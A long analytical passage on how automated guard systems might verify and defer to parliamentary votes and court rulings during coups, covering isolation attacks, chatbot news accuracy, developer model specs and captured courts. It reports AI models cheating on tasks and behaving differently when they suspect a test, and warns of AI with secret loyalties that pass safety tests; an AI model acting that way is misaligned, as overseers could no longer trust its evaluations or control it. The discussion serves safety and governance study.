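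Designers can also make authority expire. The order to clear the building might lapse after two hours unless someone renews it. If the ministry can renew it alone, the limit does little, because the ministry may control the only working line. If parliament must agree to the renewal, anyone who cuts parliament's line can make a lawful order lapse.

The length of past shutdowns gives a rough guide to these limits. A 24-hour limit would have run out during 29.2% of the 916 shutdowns recorded in the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*, and a 30-day limit during 4.6%. Blackouts during coups may last longer than average, since governments also shut down the internet for school exams. An order to use force should expire within hours. The trust list should last for months, because if it expired during a long blackout, the system would discard parliament's keys and reject the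 first genuine resolution to get through.

Satellite links bypass the national network, but governments disrupt them too. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before. They describe methods including jamming signals and seizing terminals.

A foreign government or university could relay the news instead, if it has a good source. In 1993 the US government had working telephones, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the Clinton administration dealt only with Yeltsin's side and came to see the opposition as Yeltsin's officials described it. Cables from the US embassy gave a more complicated account. A relay in Washington would have avoided the cut lines in Moscow but still passed on Yeltsin's side of the story.

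Once communications return, the system can compare its records with those kept by others, and a transparency log would show whether anyone had altered the old entries. This comes too late for legislators whom the robots have already removed, and it may not give a single answer. A system cut off since Myanmar's 2021 coup and reconnected in March 2026 would have found two parliaments. JURIST's *Myanmar parliament reconvenes for first time since military coup following contested election* reports that a new parliament opened that month after elections under army rule, while members ousted in 2021 met online and refused to recognise it.

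### A false but consistent picture

A machine may be isolated without detecting it. Suppose the ministry's technicians control its only network connection and the signal that sets its clock. They put the clock back 20 minutes and hold every incoming message for 20 minutes. At 11:08, when parliament passes its resolution, the machine's clock shows 10:48 and the latest notice to arrive, from 10:40, reports no new vote. Every signature is valid because the technicians have falsified only the time, and the delayed messages from the broadcaster and the court registry agree with the notice. The robots therefore have 20 minutes to empty the building before the machine receives word of the resolution.

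Security researchers call this an eclipse attack, because the attacker controls all of a computer's connections to the outside.

One defence is for the machine to send parliament a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Parliament signs this number together with the number of its latest resolution. The machine times the reply with an internal clock that no outside signal can change. If the technicians let the exchange through promptly, the machine receives the number of the latest resolution. If they delay or block it, the machine can at least detect that it has no current information. It can't detect a false answer signed by a captured clerk.

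The machine can also check its own cameras, which don't need a network to show whether members are sitting in the chamber. They may also show raised hands or the total on a voting board. They are useless if the power is off, as it was in Moscow, or if the members are meeting elsewhere, such as in a hotel.

### Sealed letters and Perimeter

Nuclear planners have had to prepare instructions for the loss of the whole government. A new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, to be used if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay locked in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options are reportedly to retaliate, hold fire, leave the decision to the commander or put the submarine under an ally's command.

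The government has not published the full procedure a commander would follow to decide whether the government still exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If he is right, the broadcasts serve as a "still in session" notice for the whole country, though presumably the commander would not rely on them alone.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system used special rockets to transmit launch orders to other missiles. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

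What we know of its decision process comes mainly from former insiders, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it. By his account, the leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether its links to the high command still worked. The power to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker only if there had been explosions and the links were dead. Yarynich said that the Soviet leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version, though popular accounts often describe the system that way.

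Neither arrangement, as described, treats a loss of communications as sufficient reason to act, and both leave the last step to people. A system that verifies votes and rulings has a harder problem in one respect, because seismic sensors can detect a nuclear explosion but not a vote. Its advantage is that it can pause when communications are cut.

### Four defaults

Designers have to choose what the machine does once it knows that it is cut off:

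| Default | If parliament has voided the order | If the order is still lawful | Who gains by cutting the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the last valid orders | The robots remove the legislature | The robots carry out the order | The ministry |
| Freeze | The removal stops | The building also loses its guards | Anyone who wants to storm it |
| Do only a short list of protective tasks | The removal stops and the guarding continues | The removal waits | Members who want to stay |
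| Hand over to people on site | Depends on who they are | Depends on who they are | Whoever holds the building |

Continuing is reasonable for routine work, such as locking the doors at night. It is the worst choice for an order to clear parliament, because the ministry could issue the order and then cut the links so that no vote would reach the robots. Any other default would let a saboteur suspend a lawful order by cutting the links, but a pause is usually easier to put right than the removal of a legislature.

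Freezing can be dangerous. A robot that stops in a doorway blocks it, and a lock that stays shut can trap people in a fire. The protective list avoids this if it is specific. "Protect the building" is too vague, since the ministry could argue that removing the members protects it. A better list would require the system to keep the outer doors closed to people trying to get in, let anyone inside leave, run the fire alarms and record events, and would forbid the robots to move anyone by force. If the ministry ordered the evacuation because of a real bomb, the system could still announce the threat and open the exits.

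People on site have information that the machine lacks, and in Seoul they included the Speaker. But in an occupied building, most of them may be soldiers. The designers could therefore require two people, one named in advance by parliament and one by the ministry, to both agree before the robots resume the removal. Parliament's representative might obstruct a lawful order all night, so the statute could also let a judge who comes to the building decide. The machine would have to verify the judge's identity without contacting the court.

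## How well do current AI systems judge reports of official acts?

Ordinary software can check a signature, count 151 keys or compare a ruling with a list of judges. It is much worse at identifying what kind of decision a motion contains, or whether a broadcaster and a court registry are describing the same vote. If no person is available to do this, designers would probably use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can read a resolution in seconds, but they have sometimes been bad at recognizing that a surprising event has happened.

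### The morning of Maduro's capture

On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that no credible reporting supported the claim and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. The AI critic Gary Marcus recounts the test in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

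A language model learns from text collected up to a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used. It can learn about later events only by searching the web, which is slow and expensive, so software decides for each question whether to search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center, argues that this decision, rather than the training cutoff, caused the error. When the centre put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, it searched and answered correctly, although OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

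That repeat is suggestive, but it could reflect either a fault in the search decision or a quick repair. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and thought OpenAI had already patched it. Either way, a machine that needs the answer within eight minutes can't wait for a developer to notice the problem.

Perplexity's explanation is more worrying for a crisis. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it spent less computing power on the answer. A filter like that would spend less computing power on the reports an automated system would most need to check in a constitutional crisis, though it makes sense on most days because most messages about captured presidents are false.

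Such news is surprising, but a model can give the surprise too much weight. In the earlier calculation, one report from the broadcaster multiplied the odds of a vote by 18. Suppose a model starts from a probability of one in 10,000, because parliaments almost never void an emergency decree at night. One report raises the probability to only 0.2%, and three independent reports raise it to 37%. The machine in the parliament building should start from a much higher probability, because it has just received an order to clear the chamber. If it started from the probability for an ordinary night, it would reject accurate reports of votes on the few nights when they matter.

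Outdated information can also distort a legal judgment. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026) describes a test on January 5 in which a reporter asked ChatGPT whether the capture was legal. Its answer wrongly stated that Donald Trump was not president. He had not been president when the training data ended. A verification system with the same gap could reject every order from the real president or accept one from a predecessor.

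The problem may have lasted longer for some users. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT disputed the capture. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a developer fixing one question for one tester is little reassurance.

### Accuracy on ordinary news

Larger studies give a better idea of how often chatbots get the news wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the biggest. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists the main results:

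- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major errors of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.
- Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The 20% figure is the most relevant to whether a vote took place, but the sourcing problems matter too. A system that counts independent sources has to identify where each report came from. If it gives a correct answer but attributes it to the wrong source, it could count one source twice.

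Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, found similar problems in a 2026 study that put more than 3,100 questions to a different group of chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's 90% failure rate on election questions also counts bias and poor choice of sources, which are harder to judge objectively.

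Chatbots do much better when the questions are narrow and they search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 14 days in February 2026, using 150 multiple-choice questions a day, 2,100 in all, drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0%, GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. On a similar test in 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60%.

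Multiple-choice questions make the chatbots look more accurate than they are. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options on one later day, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points. A system checking a vote would have no answer options unless its designers wrote them.

The models' accuracy depended largely on search. With search switched off, they answered 51% to 61% of the questions about the US and Canada correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Grok 4 went from less than one error a day to about 12 errors in 25 questions. So if the machine's network fails, its designers should not let a language model estimate whether parliament has voted, because the model would still give a fluent answer without any recent information.

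Even with search on, failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of the 1,497 errors. Often the model found an article on the same subject with different details and reported those details accurately. This happened most with Hindi questions, on which the chatbots averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. One BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English sources gave 10% to 12%, and the models used the English figure. A parliament that works in a language with little online coverage would have the same problem, because the model might rely on a foreign news agency's short summary of a resolution instead of the resolution itself.

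Some of the rarer mistakes resemble those a machine would have to avoid when checking an official act. In 23 of the 12,600 answers, models dropped a qualifier, such as whether a law was proposed or enacted. Models also confused the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. In another 123 answers, they found the evidence but overrode it with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. Even one misread qualifier can lead a system to mistake a motion still under debate for an adopted resolution that stops the robots.

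### Questions that contain a false claim

The message that arrives at 11:08 already contains the claim that parliament has voted. To test how chatbots handle false claims, Suzgun and colleagues asked them questions based on real news stories about the US and Canada, with one detail changed in each question. For example, a BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked about the six survivors. One answer option used the article's description of the dead, so a model would choose it if it matched words without checking whom they described. The models could also answer that there was not enough information.

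Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions did far worse on 100 of these:

| Model | Flagged or corrected the false claim | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5's score was barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Claude often flagged the false claim but then chose a wrong answer, while Grok often found the right answer without commenting on the false claim. The flag is more useful than the answer for the parliament machine, which could mark the resolution as contested whenever the model objects to something in the message and leave the final decision to other checks. Those checks would still be needed when no flag appears, because even the best of these models would have missed one false claim in five.

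The test was small and in English, and newer models have since replaced all four. Suzgun and colleagues also had no human scores for comparison, and many people would miss the switch from victims to survivors.

Chatbots did better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. They asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the error, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

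The two results probably differ largely because of what a search can find. Journalists had reported who shelled the monastery, so the truth was easy to look up. Nobody had written an article to correct the details that Suzgun and colleagues invented for their questions. A forged resolution would also be uncorrected eight minutes after the ministry's order, because nobody would have had time to deny it.

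Designers can avoid part of the problem by wording questions so that they don't assume the claim being checked. "By how many votes did parliament void the order?" assumes that parliament voided it. The system should instead use a question such as "What has parliament done this evening?" and withhold the incoming message from the model that searches for the answer. A separate program can then compare the answer with the message.

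None of these studies gave a model a forged court order or asked it to judge an order during a coup, so their error rates are only a rough guide. A genuine resolution with a valid signature would be easier to check than a news story, but forgers would try much harder to deceive the model than a researcher who swaps one detail does.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same training data, the same cutoff and often the same search software, so taking a majority vote among them can't correct errors that come from any of these.

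Asking the same question repeatedly catches random errors, because chatbots vary their wording and do not always search. But an attacker who found a message that deceived one copy of a model could send it to every building that used that model.

Models from different companies are better checks on each other. In the *Wired* test, two chatbots denied the capture and two did not. They also rely on different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers in the February study, while three of the other models almost never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts access to its site. Yet Suzgun and colleagues found that models from all four companies gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions. A second company's model is therefore worth having, but it should count as less than a second independent source, and a phone call to the clerk would add more.

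### What developers tell their models to do

A model that correctly concludes that parliament has voted must still give that vote some weight. Developers' model specs are relevant because they set out whose instructions count, and some also cover illegitimate power.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to act on behalf of its "principals", meaning Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should consider other people's interests but is not bound by their instructions, and it should treat instructions inside a document or search result as information. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text, attached files and tool results similarly have no authority by default, although someone with authority can tell the model to follow them.

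These rules protect against forged commands hidden in web pages. They also mean that the model treats a genuine parliamentary resolution, if it arrives as a file, only as evidence that parliament has voted. The model would stop in response to it only if its own values or an instruction from someone with authority led it to. In the parliament building, the operator is likely to be the interior ministry, which could leave the deference rule out. A legislature that wants the rule would have to require it by law or in the purchase contract, and check that the ministry has not removed it.

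Under Claude's constitution, Claude should refuse to help people concentrate power illegitimately, even if an operator tells it to, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process or by fraud, coercion or getting around constitutional limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A ministry that clears a parliament to prevent a vote would do badly on all three criteria. But the constitution's absolute ban covers only extreme and flagrant attempts to seize control, so Claude would have to weigh disputed orders under an emergency decree case by case.

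That judgment can go wrong in either direction. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but that rules make more sense when errors are severe enough that predictability matters, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment invites manipulation. An order to clear a parliament meets all three conditions, so their reasoning supports a specific deference rule for this case.

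Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should be suspicious of unverified messages claiming to be from Anthropic. It should be more cautious about instructions to unlock riskier behaviour than about requests to be more careful. This resembles setting a lower threshold for a stand-down than for the use of force. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has taken over its normal chain of authority, for instance by stealing the model, it should stop helping and become passive, without fighting back, which is much the same as what Parsons asks of soldiers.

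It is uncertain whether any of this would apply to a government's security system. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and colleagues say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. They also acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. A legislature would therefore still need to test the model that the ministry bought.

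### When a real crisis looks like a test

Testing is also difficult because models often raise the possibility that a situation is not real. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

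An order to clear parliament, followed eight minutes later by a vote to void it, looks very much like a scenario a researcher would invent. The evidence so far is mixed on whether a model would behave differently if it took such a report for a test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, OpenAI) compared how AI agents behave in safety tests and in real use when they meet a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during a long task. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas the usual fear is that they will do better in tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed its results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong.

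A smaller experiment on a newer model seems to point the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The two findings may also be compatible, because the added sentence both announced a test and, by mentioning "agent behaviour", hinted at what the test measured.

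If the model's behavior depends on its guess about the purpose, a wrong guess could be dangerous in the parliament building. A model that thought it was being tested on whether it refuses unlawful orders would probably stop the robots. If it thought the test was whether false messages can manipulate it, it might ignore parliament's real resolution and keep going. Both guesses are reasonable, and no one could tell from the resolution which one the model had made.

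A model may have good grounds to doubt that a situation is real, so designers can't solve this by persuading it that every situation is. Suppose parliament holds a realistic drill every month and a real crisis happens once in 20 years. With 240 drills for each crisis, a model that always assumed a drill would be right 99.6% of the time but would fail in the real crisis. If the robots are disconnected during drills, however, stopping in a drill does no harm, so the chance that the situation is a drill is no reason to continue. It is safer to have the model report what it has found and to leave the decision to stop to ordinary software, which applies the same threshold whether or not the model thinks the vote is real.

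## How could a rule of deferring to votes and rulings be exploited?

If software stops the robots whenever it verifies a vote or ruling, whoever controls the legislature or the court can also stop them, which makes both bodies more tempting targets. O'Keefe and colleagues expect pressure on judges to grow as AI agents do more important work, because one ruling could change how all the agents behave. An attacker may still forge a ruling, but one who controls the court doesn't need to. People exploited a real court in Venezuela, a real legislature in El Salvador and a real television station in Turkey.

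### A court that took over a legislature's powers

In January 2016 Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal held the opposition-controlled National Assembly in contempt for swearing in three members the court considered ineligible, and declared the Assembly's acts void (Los Angeles Times' *In power struggle, Venezuela's high court declares parliament in contempt* (2016)). The Tribunal disabled the whole legislature through a dispute over three seats, without having to keep anyone out of the chamber.

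*The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (International Commission of Jurists, 2017) describes how the Tribunal went further in two rulings in late March 2017. Judgment 155 held that immunity did not protect members of an Assembly in contempt, and ordered President Maduro to take whatever civil, military and criminal measures he thought necessary. Judgment 156, responding to a question from a state oil company, held that joint ventures did not need the Assembly's approval. It added that while the contempt lasted, the Tribunal would exercise the legislature's powers itself or delegate them to another body.

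A machine that checked signatures and counted judges would have accepted both rulings, but many people did not. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Peru recalled its ambassador and that the head of the Organization of American States spoke of a "self-inflicted coup d'etat". Venezuela's attorney general, Luisa Ortega, an official of Maduro's own government, said the rulings violated the constitution.

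The Tribunal backed down in less than 48 hours, according to *Venezuela's Recent Constitutional Crisis* (Couso, 2017). On April 1 it issued two "clarifications" that withdrew its claim to legislative power and the attack on immunity. Their text was not made public until April 4, so an automated system that waited for it would have treated the Tribunal as the legislature for three more days.

The retreat was also partial, because the other rulings against the Assembly stayed in force. In July the Tribunal cited Judgment 156 to let the government create a joint venture without the Assembly's approval. Maduro had already convened a rival constituent assembly by decree on May 1, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *No Room for Debate* (2019).

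Couso concludes that even a court under government control has to show some restraint, because it is useful to an autocrat only while it appears impartial. An automated system that checks only signatures and numbers would obey the court even if it looked biased. A rule of deferring to rulings could therefore remove one of the few reasons a captured court has to hold back.

### A legislature that replaced a court

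On May 1, 2021, El Salvador's newly elected Legislative Assembly held its first session and removed all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. The chamber had struck down several of President Nayib Bukele's pandemic measures. Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* that the removal passed with 64 of 84 votes.

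The Assembly removed El Salvador's constitutional judges with well over the two-thirds majority, or 56 votes, that the constitution requires. Hernández (2021), in *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*, accepts that the Assembly's case was sound on a strictly formal reading. But the constitution allows removal only for causes specified by law, and no law specified any. The judges also had no hearing. A machine that counted votes and looked up the threshold would have missed both defects.

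The appointment of the new judges was easier to fault. Candidates are supposed to come from a list of 30 names drawn up by the National Council on the Judiciary. Instead, the governing party's leader in the Assembly read out five names, and the Assembly approved each with 64 votes after a five-minute recess. An automated system that checked for the council's list would not have found one.

On September 3 the new chamber ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, despite explicit prohibitions in the constitution (Hernández, *The Constitutional Chamber in El Salvador and Presidential Reelection*, 2021). The electoral authority announced the next day that it would comply, because nobody could appeal the ruling (WSLS, *El Salvador court drops ban on presidential reelection*, 2021). Bukele won a second term in 2024. The electoral authority had in effect followed a deference rule, which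 helped the president keep power.

One safeguard against capture is a waiting period during which the machine ignores rulings by judges whose appointment skipped a required step. But the re-election ruling came four months after the appointments, so a 90-day wait would have ended by then. If the machine never accepted the new judges, it would have no constitutional court to defer to.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose another safeguard, a randomly drawn panel of judges. If an attacker controls one judge in ten, the chance of controlling a majority of a three-judge panel is about 3%. If the attacker controls six in ten, the chance is 65%. Random selection therefore protects well against a few corrupt judges, but not against a government that has replaced most of them.

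### Forcing people to speak or sign

On the night of July 15, 2016, soldiers attempting a coup in Turkey occupied the studios of the state broadcaster, TRT, and made the newsreader Tijen Karaş read their statement on air at gunpoint. She later told reporters that the soldiers had tied the staff's arms behind their backs and watched their every move, according to CPJ's *In Turkey, one journalist killed, several newsrooms seized in attempted coup* (2016).

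An officer who took part testified after his arrest that he was preparing to read the statement himself when he received orders to have a civilian read it (Yeni Şafak, a pro-government newspaper). Presumably the plotters thought viewers would trust a familiar face. The broadcast was authentic in every way that software could check, since a real newsreader read the statement in the real studio on the official channel.

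The statement also appeared, unsigned, on the armed forces' website, according to Daily Sabah's *Chronology of the fizzled coup attempt in Turkey* (2016). A machine that counted the broadcaster and the website as two independent sources would have found that they agreed. The defence minister called the declaration fake at 12:20 a.m. He meant that the plotters had no authority to issue it, which a machine could not have learned from either the website or the broadcast.

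The missing signature was a better clue. The army's General Staff said that the plotters had threatened its chief, Hulusi Akar, to make him sign the statement and read it on television, and that he swore at them and refused (Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish intel informed top generals hours before coup attempt, says army* (2016)). If this account is right, a rule that required his signature would have stopped the plotters, but only because he was brave enough to refuse.

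Designers can make a forced signature less useful. A member's smart card could accept a second PIN that produces a normal-looking signature secretly marked as coerced. The machine would then discount the signature without alerting the soldiers. Soldiers who know about the second PIN can threaten to punish anyone who uses it, though they may not find out in time that someone has.

The second PIN also creates a way to cheat. A member who voted freely and regretted it could claim coercion, and one whose party was about to lose could use the PIN to spoil a valid majority. Parliament could limit this by asking everyone who used the PIN to confirm or withdraw their vote once they were safe, but the result would stay contested until then.

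### Keeping members from voting

Arresting members can be easier than making them sign. If the parliament in the earlier example needs 151 of its 300 members to void an order, a government with 120 loyal members can block the vote by keeping only 30 of the other 180 away.

An emergency rule that counts only the members who are free to attend can let a government create a majority by arresting its opponents. In a legislature of 300, a government with 120 loyal members is short of the 151 votes it needs. If it arrests 70 opponents, 230 members remain, the majority falls to 116, and the loyal members can pass anything they like.

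It is safer to keep the threshold at 151 and let detained or blockaded members vote from wherever they are, provided the law already allows remote voting. This still fails if soldiers take the members' cards and phones. If more than 20 members report through their cards that someone is holding them or blocking their way, the robots could also stop removing people from the chamber until parliament has met.

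Under this rule, 21 members could lie to stop a lawful evacuation. Checks by the electoral commission or by reporters on the street would help, but they take time. The false reports would carry the members' names, so a court could punish those members later. The pause gives them no power to start anything, so a lie gains them less than an arrest gains the government under the emergency rule.

### Contradictory acts

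An attacker who can't win a vote can try to make it contested. If the machine keeps following its orders whenever an act is contested, the ministry needs only one loyal judge to declare parliament's vote invalid, and the operation continues even though parliament voted to stop it. If the machine stops instead, any judge who dislikes the government can halt a lawful operation.

Designers can reduce this risk by listing in advance which court may rule on which question, so that fifty orders from local judges would have no effect. The machine could also apply the same checks to a challenge as to the vote being challenged. Neither rule helps when two bodies with strong claims contradict each other. In El Salvador, the Constitutional Chamber declared its own removal unconstitutional half an hour after the Assembly's decision. Both acts were genuine, and the chamber normally had the final say on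 what the constitution allows.

People at the court also wavered. At 9:35 that evening, a police officer ordered the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the removed judges out, and the officer who received the order said he could not carry it out. Before 11, police escorted the new judges inside. A machine that controlled the court's doors could have kept the old judges' passes working and refused to issue new ones until the dispute was settled. That default is reasonable for a few days, but it favours whoever is already in office. A judge whom the legislature had properly removed for taking bribes could rule the removal invalid and use the default to stay on.

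### The trust list and the software

An attacker who can edit the trust list can exploit the rule without controlling parliament. They can replace the members' public keys with their own, and the machine will then accept the attacker's resolutions and reject parliament's.

The night before El Salvador's new Assembly took office, the logos on its official website and social media pages changed without explanation. If the website had also published the members' keys, whoever changed the logos might have been able to change the keys.

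Designers can require several institutions, such as parliament's clerk, the supreme court and the electoral commission, to approve every change to the list. They can also publish each change in a transparency log and delay it by 30 days, so that people have time to object. In El Salvador, a 30-day delay would have kept a machine from recognising both the judges chosen that evening and the Assembly that chose them, since this was its members' first day. Such a delay would therefore help a president who wanted to stop an incoming legislature.

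The electoral commission could solve this by entering the winners' keys soon after the election and setting a date for them to take effect. Outgoing members' keys would expire on the same day. But if the election result is in dispute, the rival sides would have a reason to fight for control of the commission.

Changing the software is a more thorough attack, because altered software can ignore a correct list. Forethought warns about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would pass safety tests and later act for one person. Buying from several suppliers protects against this only if they use AI from different developers, since otherwise one developer could compromise all the systems. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch built from simple fixed code, so that people can shut a system down even if its AI misbehaves.

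An off-switch can stop compromised robots from attacking parliament, but attackers could also use it to disable robots that are defending parliament. Splitting control of the switch among several people makes it harder to steal but unavoidably slower to use.

### Why full deference could let a court stage a coup

Forethought argues against full deference. Any set of rules will have ambiguous cases that somebody has to interpret. It would be natural to train AI systems to predict the ruling of a committee, or of a court for legal questions, and to act on that prediction. But if powerful AI systems throughout government and the military did whatever the court said, the court could award itself all the powers of the state and the systems would enforce its decision.

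Forethought points out that courts don't have this power today, because people would not go along with a sufficiently unreasonable judgment. If a supreme court baselessly claimed legislative and executive power, the army would be unlikely to support it.

Venezuela's Tribunal made nearly that claim in 2017, at least for legislative power, and officials and foreign governments forced it to retreat. This supports Forethought's argument, but other evidence suggests the human check is weaker than Forethought assumes. For more than a year before that, Venezuelan institutions had gone along with rulings that voided the Assembly's acts. In El Salvador, the electoral authority accepted the re-election ruling within a day. People resist a sudden and shocking judgment more readily than they resist a series of smaller ones, or one that suits the officials who must carry it out.

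Even a weak check is worth keeping, though, and full deference would remove it. Forethought considers two ways to avoid this.

The first is for the AI to predict what the court would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. American federal courts already do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would rule on an unsettled question of state law. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it would be wrong to base such a prediction on the fact that a particular judge takes bribes. They would hold AI agents to the same standard, so an agent should not consider its ability to intimidate a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon.

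The comparison fails once the court has ruled. A federal court predicts how a state's highest court would decide because that court has not yet ruled, and it follows the ruling once there is one. An AI system facing a captured court would have to keep its prediction even after the court ruled otherwise. That prediction would have been easy in El Salvador's re-election case because of the text of the country's constitution. Constitutional text would have helped little in the American dispute over proxy voting, where 17 judges split nine to eight and either side could have won without anyone acting in bad faith.

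False alarms would also be common. Suppose one ruling in 1,000 comes from a captured court, and the system flags 90% of those as rulings no honest court would make, along with 2% of the rulings from honest courts. Out of 100,000 rulings, it flags 90 from captured courts and 1,998 from honest ones, so about 96% of the flags are wrong. A flag therefore justifies asking people to review the ruling, but not disobeying it.

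A system that predicts how a court would rule must also specify which judges it is predicting. On the night of May 1, the old chamber and the new one would have given different answers. The system could rely on the court's views as of an earlier date, but it would then ignore later changes in the law made honestly by properly appointed judges.

The other alternative is for the AI to interpret the law itself. Forethought objects that someone may find an unanticipated loophole and the AI may act on it. El Salvador's Assembly relied on this kind of reading when it cited its power to remove judges without addressing the lack of cause for removing them. Training an AI to reject unreasonable loopholes would help, but people disagree about what is unreasonable.

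Coan and Surden (2025) argue that a judge who uses a language model to interpret the constitution still has to make moral and political choices, including whether and how to use the model. In a shorter Lawfare essay, they call this the "law of conservation of judgment", because AI only moves the choices to another stage or makes them less visible. Whoever wrote the instructions for the machine in the parliament building, perhaps a contractor working for the interior ministry, would make many of those choices. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) also warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralised, brittle and malleable.

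Forethought doesn't choose between these approaches. Its argument is strong against full deference but weaker against a rule that lets a court stop machines but never start them. Such a court couldn't send robots to seize the presidential palace, but it could still disarm the guards.

### Five designs compared

Three scenarios show how the choice of rule matters:

- **Blocked vote:** The ministry orders the robots to clear parliament. Parliament votes the order void, but soldiers keep the result from reaching the machine.
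- **Forged ruling:** The robots are guarding parliament against an armed group. A forger with a stolen court key sends a ruling that orders them to stop.
- **Captured court:** Parliament votes the ministry's order void and the machine receives the result. A court full of newly installed judges then rules that the president may govern by decree and that the robots must clear the building.

| Design | Blocked vote | Forged ruling | Captured court |
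|---|---|---|---|
| Obey any authenticated act | Robots clear the building | Guards stop | Robots clear the building |
| Let acts stop machines but never start them | Robots clear the building | Guards stop | Robots stay stopped |
| Act only when legislature and court agree | Robots clear the building | Guards stay | Robots clear the building, because parliament can't stop them alone |
| Rely on the AI's own judgment | Robots may refuse the order anyway | Guards may stay or stop | Robots may refuse or obey |
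| Refer to a human panel | Panel may hear of the vote another way | Panel can phone the court if there is time | Depends on who chose the panel |

A rule of obeying any authenticated act gives the worst results, since the robots do what the attacker wants in all three scenarios. Its defenders can argue that it is simple to test, and that machines that pick which rulings to follow would also threaten the rule of law. That argument is persuasive for a bail order sent to a prison, but much less so for an order to use force against legislators.

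If votes and rulings can only stop machines, a captured court can't use them to order machines to act, but a forger can still use a fake ruling to stop the machines guarding parliament. Designers can limit this by letting one ruling suspend the guarding of the doors for only ten minutes. The forger could send six rulings to get an hour, so each further pause should require confirmation from a new source.

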